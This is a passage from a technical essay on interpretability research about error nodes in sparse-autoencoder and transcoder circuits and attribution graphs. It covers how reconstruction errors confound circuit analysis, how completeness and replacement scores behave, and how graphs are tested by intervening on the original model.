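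Marks and colleagues repeated the test with error nodes removed. Without the residual-stream errors, the model performed very poorly, and adding more features to the circuit could not make up for the loss. Removing only the attention and MLP errors hurt performance less.

The variance of the errors doesn't explain this difference. In Pythia-70M, the SAEs explained a similar share of the variance at all three kinds of location, but they had very different effects on the loss when the researchers inserted them one at a time on general text:

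| Location | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream after each layer | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The largest increase, 0.58, came from a residual-stream SAE that explained 96% of the variance. A likely reason is that an attention or MLP error affects only what one sublayer adds, while a residual-stream error can include anything earlier layers have written. Later layers have no other source for that information at that token.

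However, when Marks and colleagues ablated a circuit's features and kept everything else, including all the errors, removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task. So the errors don't contain a second, self-sufficient mechanism for agreement. The model seems to need both the features and the residual-stream errors, as it would if the main route ran partly through each.

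The circuits that people can read are also far from complete. For the case study of agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose a threshold that gave circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. In the first version of the paper, they also observed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested using this share as a measure of SAE quality. For someone building a graph, it is arguably a better measure than FVU because it concerns the behavior being studied.

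### A replication with a different score

The result about the errors might depend on how the method scores nodes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the output backwards through the network using a separate rule for each type of layer. Several of these rules treat a quantity as fixed, such as the attention weights or the factor that normalizes an activation, which makes the coefficient less noisy than an ordinary gradient.

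The choice of score can matter a great deal. In a different task, GPT-2 Large had to identify the indirect object of a sentence. For the model's MLP outputs, attribution patching scores had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching effects, while relevance patching scores had a correlation of 0.956.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then repeated the agreement experiment on Pythia-70M, with three of the four sentence types. Removing the residual-stream errors again severely disrupted the model, and removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The finding is therefore not an artifact of integrated gradients. But they used the same model and SAEs as Marks and colleagues, so the replication can't show whether other dictionaries would leave equally important errors.

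### A closer look at Gemma 2 2B

The AI Safety Camp project *what is the functional role of sae errors* studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause in Gemma-2-2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Its prompts included "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should prefer "go" to "goes". The researchers scored nodes by attribution patching, after checking that it agreed closely with exact patching for residual-stream errors. The highest-scoring errors were at the last token, "hate", so most of the experiments concern that token.

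The researchers first had to fix a problem with the faithfulness score, a ratio that can become very large when its denominator is small. If the full model's metric is 0.5, the fully ablated model's is 0.4, and the circuit's is 1.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 10. Many prompts had such extreme scores because the model hardly preferred either verb form, so they kept only prompts where the correct form led by more than 4 logits, or odds of about 55 to 1. This left 16,433 of the original 50,538 prompts.

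On the filtered prompts, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Even that average was misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. The team selected nodes using a different score than Marks and colleagues did, and doesn't claim that the original results have the same flaw. Still, the split is a good reason to check the distribution behind any reported average faithfulness. The filter limits the later results to the third of prompts on which the model was most confident.

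### Ablating the errors and restoring features

In the published circuit for this task, the researchers noticed a long chain of error nodes running from layer to layer at the last token. A feature for plural subjects appeared further up, at layer 18. They suspected that the errors were unfinished versions of this feature.

The idea comes from Anthropic's work on what it calls cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each compute part of a feature. An SAE trained on only one layer might not capture the unfinished parts, which would then remain in the error until the feature was complete. If the errors contained only these parts, restoring the plural-subject feature should repair the damage from removing the errors.

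The team replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then kept the errors ablated but returned selected features to their values from the normal run. No single feature was enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.85, depending on the variant of the experiment. This recovered between 71% and 83% of the lost faithfulness. Restoring features only in layers 16 and 17 helped little.

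Returning a feature to its normal value can help only if the ablation had changed that value, so the recovery is good evidence that much of the damage passes through these features. If removing the errors disturbs many features at once, the errors are probably a common cause of those features, as E was of J and K, and a graph without error nodes leaves that cause out.

The experiment can't identify what information the features receive from the errors. Restoring the features bypasses everything upstream, so it would work equally well whether the errors contained unfinished features, complete features that the dictionary missed, or only something that later layers need to function. The remaining gap in faithfulness suggests that some of the effect doesn't pass through the restored features.

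To locate the important errors, the team ablated them over different ranges of layers. Faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1 when they ablated small groups of adjacent errors before about layer 10. Errors in layers 11–18 mattered most, and ablating all of them lowered faithfulness to about 0.3. When the team ablated errors cumulatively from the first layer onward, faithfulness declined mostly gradually, with a sharper drop at layer 18.

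For comparison, they ablated features whose estimated effects added up to a similar amount. In the early and middle layers, this generally hurt performance less than ablating the errors. The team doesn't consider the comparison conclusive, since those layers contain few important features at the last token. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, so a small effect from ablating a few errors doesn't prove that those errors normally go unused.

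The errors in the last layers seem to behave differently. In the published circuit, the error at layer 24 has a negative effect on the task, although two features have strongly positive edges into it. This is possible because the node's score combines everything in the vector, including parts that those two features don't control. A single label for an error node may therefore be wrong.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

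Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that researchers often judge a component's importance by comparing the model's performance with and without it. Researchers can remove a component in several ways. For an error node, mean ablation replaces the error with its average over the dataset, while zero ablation sets it to zero.

Suppose the error along some direction is 4 for plural subjects and 2 for singular ones. Mean ablation sets it to 3 on every prompt, which removes the information about grammatical number but keeps what the prompts have in common. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is outside its original range. If a later component works only when the value is above 1, it keeps running under mean ablation but shuts off on every prompt under zero ablation.

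Only the varying part of the error can cause confounding, so mean ablation is the more relevant test for it. The average has to be taken over the prompts that the graph describes, because an error that is constant on these prompts may vary in general text. Zero ablation tests more broadly whether the computation needs the error at all, including its constant part, but it is more likely to push the model into a state that never arose in training.

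In Gemma-2-2B, replacing groups of errors with zeros did more damage than replacing them with their averages, whereas for features the choice made little difference. The team takes this as rough evidence that the errors carry information common to the whole task, such as the fact that every sentence contains a relative clause. The constant part of the errors might instead merely keep the activation within its usual range, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

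Restoration showed the opposite pattern, working better with the errors set to zero than with mean ablation. With zeroed errors, restoring the top 100 features brought faithfulness back to 1.0 already in layers 16–19. The researchers found this counterintuitive and have no explanation. The result shows that a recovery figure such as 0.8 depends on the ablation method and shouldn't be quoted as a property of the errors themselves.

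### What the errors might be doing

The chain of errors fits the idea that features are spread across layers, but that idea now seems incomplete. It predicted that restoring one feature would be enough, but the team had to restore about 25. A revised version, in which many features form gradually, is consistent with the results but harder to refute.

The simplest alternative is that the errors contain complete features missing from the dictionary. The researchers are reluctant to accept this, because agreement is such a common task that a dozen SAEs in a row should not all miss the same feature. They also find it odd that the errors connect so strongly to one another and so weakly to features in the same layers.

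Neither point seems very strong. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so they can miss a direction that adds little to the variance even if it matters for a common task. If the SAE at layer 11 misses a direction, the SAE at layer 12 may well miss it too, because it receives nearly the same residual stream. This would produce a chain of connected error nodes like the one in the circuit.

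The researchers also suggest that the errors hold redundant mechanisms, perhaps crude ones from early in training that better features have since superseded. This is the weakest of the explanations, because removing a backup should do limited damage while the main mechanism still works, but removing the errors nearly eliminated performance. An early mechanism could remain in the errors and be essential to the computation, but then it would not be redundant.

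The patching result mentioned earlier suggests that the errors carry information about the subject's number, since errors taken from a prompt that called for the other verb form shifted the model toward that form. But removing the errors may also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so that those layers fail to compute their usual features. This would explain both the collapse and the recovery, even if the errors carried no information about the subject. Some of the damage from ablation could come from this effect, so the ablation results may overstate how much information the errors carry.

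The data therefore count against pure redundancy and against unusual inputs as the only cause. They can't distinguish features spread across layers from features missing at every layer, since both explanations predict errors that vary with the subject and feed the features in layers 18 and 19. Restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, using the split that Engels and colleagues proposed, might show which part matters, but it wouldn't distinguish these two explanations either.

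A more direct test would compare the errors for singular and plural subjects layer by layer. If the difference keeps roughly the same direction from layer 11 to layer 18, a single missing feature is the more likely explanation. If each layer adds a new component and the sum gradually approaches the direction of a known feature, that would suggest the feature is built in stages. The researchers had planned to run this test with crosscoders, dictionaries that describe several layers at once with a shared set of features, but too many of their features never became active, and they couldn't make the reconstruction accurate enough.

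## Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a circuit graph for a single prompt. Each edge shows how much one node adds to another's input on that prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced these graphs in their current form and applied them to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of their prompts is a made-up name followed by the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG".

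Attribution graphs contain error nodes, as sparse feature circuits do. But in an attribution graph, error nodes have only outgoing edges, so the graph cannot show what caused an error.

### The local replacement model

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder that approximates every MLP in the network. The transcoder can replace the MLPs, giving what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. They tested this model on prompts where the original 18-layer model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest dictionary, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's half the time. Errors can build up because a mistake at one layer changes the input to the next.

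To get closer to the original model, they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record, at every layer and token, the MLP's true output $y$ and the transcoder's reconstruction $\hat{y}$. They then replace the MLP with the transcoder plus the recorded difference, $e = y - \hat{y}$, which they treat as a constant.

The method also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors that normalize the residual stream before a sublayer reads it. The only nonlinearity left is in the features, which stay at zero until their input passes a threshold.

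Much of this procedure comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues list error nodes among their additions to it.

### Edges that add up

The edges extend the formula given earlier for the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another, $a_i\,(d_i \cdot u_j)$. In the same notation, and with an ordinary transcoder at each layer, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

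$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, u_t .$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a vector written at the source arrives at the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If the only route is the residual stream at one token, $J$ does nothing except apply the frozen normalization. A cross-layer feature writes a different vector at each layer, so its edge is a sum over the layers it writes to before $t$:

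$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\, u_t .$$

For an error node, the recorded vector $e$ replaces $a_s d_s$, as the embedding vector does for a token embedding node. The output nodes are the logits of the most likely next tokens.

Since everything between features is now linear, the edges into a feature add up to exactly the input it received in the original model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore describe the edge weights as exact direct effects, given the model's attention patterns and normalization factors. This exactness is an advantage over gradient estimates, which can be badly wrong for large changes. But it applies only to direct effects, and most questions about a circuit concern effects that pass through several nodes.

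### Errors that come from nowhere

The earlier example with S, A, E and B shows what goes wrong. S affects B through the feature A and also through E, the part of the reconstruction error that B reads. On a prompt where S is 1 and both noise terms are zero, A is 1, E is 0.5 and B is 1.4. The attribution graph has edges of 1.0 from S to A, 1.0 from A to B, and 0.4 from E to B. The edges into B add up to 1.4, which is the correct value of B.

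Suppose someone uses the graph to predict the effect of setting S to zero. The path through A disappears, but E has no incoming edge, so they keep its contribution and predict that B falls to 0.4. In the network, setting S to zero also reduces E and B to zero. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". A sparse feature circuit like those Marks and colleagues build would have an edge from S to E and would give the correct prediction here.

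The prediction of 0.4 could also have been correct. If E were 0.5 on this prompt for some reason unrelated to S, the attribution graph would be the same, but setting S to zero would not change E. So the graph cannot show whether E depends on S.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, which leaves the errors unexplained but keeps the graph's edges exact. An error is the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's, so finding its causes would mean tracing effects back through the original MLP, which transcoders are designed to avoid. Because the MLP is nonlinear, a gradient through it would give only approximate edges, and they would no longer add up to the error.

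Error nodes reveal some confounding but not all of it. If one error feeds two later features, as E fed J and K, the graph shows the error as their common cause, which a graph of features alone would omit. But if an earlier feature drives the errors at two different layers, the graph shows those errors as unrelated sources. The long chain of error nodes in the agreement circuit for Gemma-2-2B suggests that errors at neighboring layers depend on each other.

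An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so there is no variation across which its error nodes could be independent or correlated. This becomes a problem when someone uses the graph as a causal model to predict what the network would do if a feature changed. They are then treating the error nodes as the independent error terms of a structural equation, which isn't justified because the error nodes are not independent.

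The open-source library *circuit-tracer* also computes edges from error nodes but none into them. Some recent papers describe graphs without mentioning error nodes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) includes the error in its replacement model but lists only token embeddings, features and output logits as nodes, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list. If a graph does omit the error nodes, the edges into a feature don't add up to its input, and a reader cannot tell how much is missing.

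### Why an exact match proves little

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original. This match is not strong support for the graph because, as with sparse feature circuits, it would hold for any dictionary, even one whose features were never active.

An exact match between the local replacement model and the original model therefore tests the code, not the features. Measuring how well the transcoders perform without the error terms is a better test of the features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generation models, reports this performance separately from the exactness of its local replacement model.

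Hanna and Ameisen note that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. Even a tiny change to the input can break it. Suppose that near $x = 1$ an MLP computes $2x - 1$, while the transcoder computes $x$. At $x = 1$ both give 1, so the error is zero. If an earlier feature raises $x$ to 2, the MLP gives 3 but the transcoder gives 2.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value, while the local replacement model is guaranteed to match only the value. Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, and they treat their graphs as hypotheses to test by perturbing features in the original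 model.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Because the match is always exact, it can't show how much of a graph consists of features and how much of errors. Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores to measure this, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formulas.

The first step is to take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node:

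$$P_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s'\to t}|}.$$

So $P_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. For example, if a feature supplies half the input to another feature, which supplies a fifth of the input to the output, the path has a strength of 0.1. The influence matrix adds up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes:

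$$Q = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I .$$

The completeness score works node by node. For each feature, and for the output, it takes the share $f_v$ of the node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v Q_{\text{out},v}\, f_v}{\sum_v Q_{\text{out},v}},$$

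where the output itself has a weight of 1.

The replacement score concerns whole paths. Every path to the output starts either at a token or at an error node, and the total strength of all these paths is 1. The score is the part that starts at tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tokens}} Q_{\text{out},i}.$$

Error nodes have no inputs, so no path that starts at a token can pass through one. The score is therefore the share of influence that one can trace from the prompt to the output through features.

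In a simple example, a chain runs from a token through two features to the output. Each node after the token takes 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node. The share $f_v$ is 0.80 at each of these nodes, so completeness is 0.80. The path from the token has a strength of $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51$, which is the replacement score. The other 0.49 comes from the three error nodes. Starting with the one nearest the output, they contribute 0.20, 0.16 and about 0.13.

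With ten steps instead of three, the completeness score would still be 0.80, but the replacement score would fall to 0.11. Completeness gives partial credit for each well-explained step, so a high score is weak evidence that anyone can trace an output back to the prompt. The replacement score is more relevant to a claim about a long path.

### Why the scores are not shares of an effect

Because the completeness score is computed from absolute values, a score of 0.90 does not mean that features account for 90% of what the model does. Suppose an output receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error. The absolute values add up to 10, so the features' share is 0.90. But the net input is 2, and the error supplies half of it.

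The scores can also be too low. If a feature contributes +2 and two errors contribute +4 and −4, the feature's share is only 0.20, even though removing both errors would leave the net input unchanged.

Splitting a contribution among more features can also raise the scores without reducing the error. Suppose a node receives +4 from a feature and +1 from an error, so the feature's share is 0.80. If another dictionary represents the same +4 as two features that contribute +7 and −3, the features' share rises to 10/11, or 0.91, although the error still contributes +1. An error node, however, has only one edge to each target, so opposite contributions within the error vector cancel before the absolute value is taken.

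Zhuo and colleagues may have seen something like this in Qwen3-8B-Base. They compared four cross-layer transcoders that differ in how they limit the number of active features:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
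| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The dictionary with the largest reconstruction error has the second-highest score on both measures. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths. Most of the differences between dictionaries are also small, given that each score is an average over 100 prompts.

The scores also don't depend on where an error came from. In the example with S, A, E and B, 71% of B's input comes from A whether or not S drives the error, but the graph misses part of the effect of S only if S drives it.

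### Pruning

A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, which is too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues first keep the smallest set of nodes that carries about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the smallest set of edges that carries about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For longer prompts, researchers may also leave out minor features from the start. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, trace only the 7,500 most influential.

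When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, they give the completeness score at four settings:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to take in at a glance is therefore much less complete than the original. Pruning even one feature from a long path can lower the scores sharply. If we prune the first feature from the three-step chain, completeness falls from 0.80 to 0.44, and replacement falls to zero because no path from the token is left.

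When influence is missing because features were pruned, a researcher can loosen the pruning threshold to see which features carried it, but no threshold will recover influence lost to reconstruction error. A paper should therefore report the score both before and after pruning, so that readers can tell the two apart.

The diagrams in papers are usually smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues select the parts that interest them by hand and group similar features together. They choose not to score the result because it leaves out dull but necessary features such as "this is a math problem". The scores are easy enough to calculate, though. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports an average replacement score of 0.53 and completeness of 0.83 for selected parts of two graphs about capital cities.

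### What graphs score in practice

The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and an error of 21.7%. These figures are averages over layers.

Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs from two dictionaries of 10 million features each, using an example prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders at each layer have almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on the output starts at an error node, more than three times the average reconstruction error. On the full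 set of 260 evaluation prompts, changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other choice of method.

Differences in path length probably explain most of the gap in replacement score. For a different prompt, about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each step loses 20% in the first case and 22% in the second, the scores would be about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. This check is rough because the path lengths come from another prompt and a real graph mixes paths of many lengths.

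Shorter paths leave fewer places for errors to enter, which is a benefit if the missing steps were only repetition. But they may also hide steps that the model really takes. In the per-layer graph for the capitals prompt, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds then reinforce each other in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the cross-layer graph does not show this exchange, and that it is unfaithful if the model does work this way. Some of the cross-layer graph's higher score would then come from leaving out part of the computation.

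Scores vary a good deal from one study to another:

| Work | Model | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, one prompt | 18-layer research model | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 100 prompts | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27–32% | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports even higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, although its dictionaries leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained. The highest scores in this group therefore don't come from the dictionaries with the smallest reconstruction error.

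Because the models and prompts differ, this comparison does not show that the dictionaries for GPT-2 are better. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts whose next token was hard to guess. The token had to be rare and not appear earlier in the text, and the model had to predict it correctly without being nearly certain. Draye and colleagues' example graph, which has a replacement score of 0.77, is for the much simpler task of naming the opposite of "large".

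Both scores also rose with conversation length in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), which scored graphs for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The graphs used SAEs at four layers, with one node for each feature and turn. The paper suggests that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, but it did not test this.

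They also found that the dictionary with the highest scores had a slightly higher error in reconstructing individual tokens than another dictionary (0.167 compared with 0.162). Comparing these scores is most useful when the model, prompts and number of active features are the same.

### What neither score counts

Some omissions other than reconstruction error don't lower a graph's scores. One is the computation of attention patterns, which the graph treats as frozen. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three years as options. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that computation affects the answer by changing where the model attends. In the acronym example, the word "National" has little influence in the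 graph, perhaps for the same reason.

Both scores are calculated from the graph's edges, so an effect that works only through attention patterns cannot reduce them. Some newer graphs cover some of these effects. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B with extra nodes for attention.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, which may be an important part of why the model answers. Neither these features nor their suppression appears in the graph. A researcher can add an inactive feature by hand, but only after suspecting that it matters.

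### A graph made almost entirely of errors

The clearest failure that Ameisen and colleagues report involves a disguised request for malicious software. The prompt contained misspellings and erratic capital letters that made the words hard to recognize, and the model refused the request.

In the graph, refusal-related features are active just before the model's answer, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, which makes it impossible to trace the refusal back to whatever the model recognized in the request. The researchers aren't surprised, because the text is so unlike typical prompts that the transcoder probably reconstructs it poorly.

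An average score on ordinary text does not reveal this, and unusual inputs are often the ones safety researchers most want to explain. The error nodes at least make the failure obvious. In a graph of features alone, the refusal features would still have had a few inputs from elsewhere in the prompt, and a reader could easily have mistaken those for the cause.

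## Testing a graph by intervening on the original model

The scores of an attribution graph can't show whether an earlier feature caused one of its errors. Testing this requires an experiment on the original network. *DifFRACT* points out that perturbing the local replacement model is bound to produce results that agree with the graph, because the graph was extracted from that model.

### Freezing the error and recomputing it

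The most direct test is to change an upstream feature in two runs and measure a later target in each. In the first run, the network recomputes everything. In the second, the later features still update, but we hold the later reconstruction errors at their values from before the change. The difference between the two results is the effect carried through the error.

This follows from the definition of a path effect. In path patching, as Geiger and colleagues define it, a researcher changes a "sender" variable, lets the change reach only certain "receivers", and can freeze other variables at their old values. Here the sender is the upstream feature, the receivers are the later features, and the frozen variables are the errors. Let $z$ and $e$ be the feature activations and the error at a later layer, $z'$ and $e'$ their values after the change, and $m(z, e)$ the target. Then

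$$\underbrace{m(z',e') - m(z,e)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{m(z',e) - m(z,e)}_{\text{error frozen}} + \underbrace{m(z',e') - m(z',e)}_{\text{carried by the error}}.$$

In the example with S, A, E and B, raising S by one unit raises A by 1.0 and E by 0.5. B then rises by 1.0 with E frozen and by 1.4 with E recomputed, so 0.4 of S's effect on B goes through the error. If E's cause were unrelated to S, B would rise by 1.0 in both runs.

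When features and errors interact, the share assigned to the error depends on how it is measured. Suppose B also contained the term $0.5\,A E$, and A and E both started at zero. Raising S would then raise B by 1.65, or by 1.0 with E frozen, so the test would assign 0.65 to the error. Making the same change to E alone, with A at its old value, would raise B by only 0.4. The remaining 0.25 appears only when A and E both change, so it is worth running both tests and reporting the error's contribution as a range, here 0.4 to 0.65.

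Results for separate layers also can't be added. If two neighboring SAEs miss the same direction in the residual stream, freezing the error at either layer may remove the same 0.4. Adding the two differences would give 0.8, while freezing both errors together would give the correct 0.4.

The test can detect only errors that depend on the feature we change. If an error affects J and K but doesn't depend on S, changing S won't detect it. To find such a common cause, we have to change the error itself, for example by replacing it with its value from another prompt, and check whether both J and K change.

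### A test on Pythia-70M

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* includes such a test on Pythia-70M, with TopK SAEs at layers 3 and 4 that keep only the 16 largest feature activations at each token. The prompts are phrases such as "The author near the cabinets", and the target is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. The researcher scaled one layer-3 feature at the last token to 0, 0.5 or 0.9 times its value, then patched the exact new layer-4 features into the model along with the old layer-4 error.

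Without the recomputed error, the patch missed the true change in the target by an average of 0.269 logits over the 4,893 interventions with a large enough true effect. Predicting no change was more accurate, missing by an average of 0.237 logits. With the recomputed error, the patch reproduced the effect exactly, which was guaranteed because the new features and the new error add up to the new activation.

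This could mean that most of the effect runs through the error, but it could also result from how a TopK SAE selects its features. Suppose an SAE has two features, one for each coordinate of the activation, and keeps only one of them. On the activation (1.0, 0.9), it keeps the first feature, so the reconstruction is (1.0, 0) and the error is (0, 0.9). If an intervention raises the second coordinate by 0.2, the SAE switches to the second feature, the reconstruction becomes (0, 1.1), and the error becomes (1.0, 0). Combining the new features with the old error gives (0, 2.0), although the true activation is (1.0, 1.1). A target that reads the first coordinate would fall by 1.0 in the frozen run, even though the intervention didn't change that coordinate. The test would then measure an effect of +1.0 through the error, but this effect only cancels the drop caused by the SAE switching features.

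Such switches are common. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection typically changed the reconstruction by 1.25–1.72 times as much as the activation itself changed, and the change in the error cancelled the excess. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose features rise smoothly from zero, this ratio was only 0.045.

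Another version of the test kept the original selection of features and estimated their new activations from gradients. With the error still frozen, the average miss fell from 0.269 to 0.146. Much of the original miss therefore seems to come from changes in which features were selected, rather than from information the SAE had missed. The remaining 0.146 includes the inaccuracy of the gradient estimates, so it doesn't isolate the error's contribution. A researcher who runs this test on a TopK dictionary should run it both with the selection fixed and with it free to change. The result comes from a single pair of SAEs, one task and changes at one token, so it is weak evidence of how much information errors carry in general.

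Leaving out the change in the error also makes predictions less accurate over longer paths. In another experiment, on ordinary text, the researcher predicted how features would change two layers after an intervention. Following the change in the activation through both layers gave an error of 0.053, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Passing on only the change in the middle layer's features gave an error of 0.884, even with the original selection kept.

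### Perturbing the replacement model

For attribution graphs, the test applies the same perturbation to two models and observes the effects. The local replacement model, which is already available, holds each reconstruction error constant, while the original model recomputes the errors after the perturbation.

Ameisen and colleagues made this comparison on their 18-layer model. They perturbed both models at a single token by changing an upstream feature, adding a feature's encoder direction to the residual stream, or adding a random direction. They then compared how the activations changed at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4 times the squared length of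 either, so the mismatch at this layer could be almost entirely in direction.

The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer. The direction became gradually less accurate, while the magnitude could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but they were slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on magnitude. A lower reconstruction error on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that the error will stay the same when a feature is changed.

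Reconstruction error causes only part of this mismatch. The replacement model also keeps the old normalization factors, which the original model recomputes. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model halves the factor that multiplies the stream before the next sublayer, but the replacement model leaves it unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this difference explains much of the mismatch in magnitude.

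Attention can't explain these figures, because the researchers froze the attention patterns in both models. In an ordinary run, however, a changed feature can also change where the model attends, which would further reduce the accuracy of the graph's predictions. One could isolate the reconstruction error by freezing both attention and normalization in the original model too, so that the only remaining difference would be that the original model recomputes the errors.

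Even that difference wouldn't always indicate a missing feature. It may come from a transcoder that matches the MLP on the original prompt but has the wrong slope there, as in the earlier example. The test would correctly show that the graph mispredicts the intervention, but the remedy might be to fit the transcoder's existing features better.

### Does the graph predict ablations?

A narrower test is to remove one feature from the original model and see whether its influence on another feature in the graph predicts the change in that feature. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the change in each later feature. The Spearman correlation between the graph's influence and the measured effect averaged 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than direct edge weights or activation strength did.

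This is good evidence that the graphs pick out features that matter, but weaker evidence about omitted paths. A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, and the researchers computed it on absolute values, so it would be the same if every effect were 40% larger than the graph implied, or if some effects had the opposite sign.

Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They add the change in a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and otherwise hold those outputs at their original values. This also freezes the reconstruction errors in that range, while errors in later layers can still change, so the choice of range partly determines which paths the experiment includes. In this experiment, the range ended two layers after the one where the feature reads the residual stream.

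Ameisen and colleagues note that such an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen, because it adds the same vector that the researchers used to calculate the edge. The real test is whether the effect continues as predicted. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but C should also fall if the graph is right.

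Some of their case studies do well on this test. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, using separate groups of features for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This changed the last digit but had little effect on the features for approximate size, as the graph predicted.

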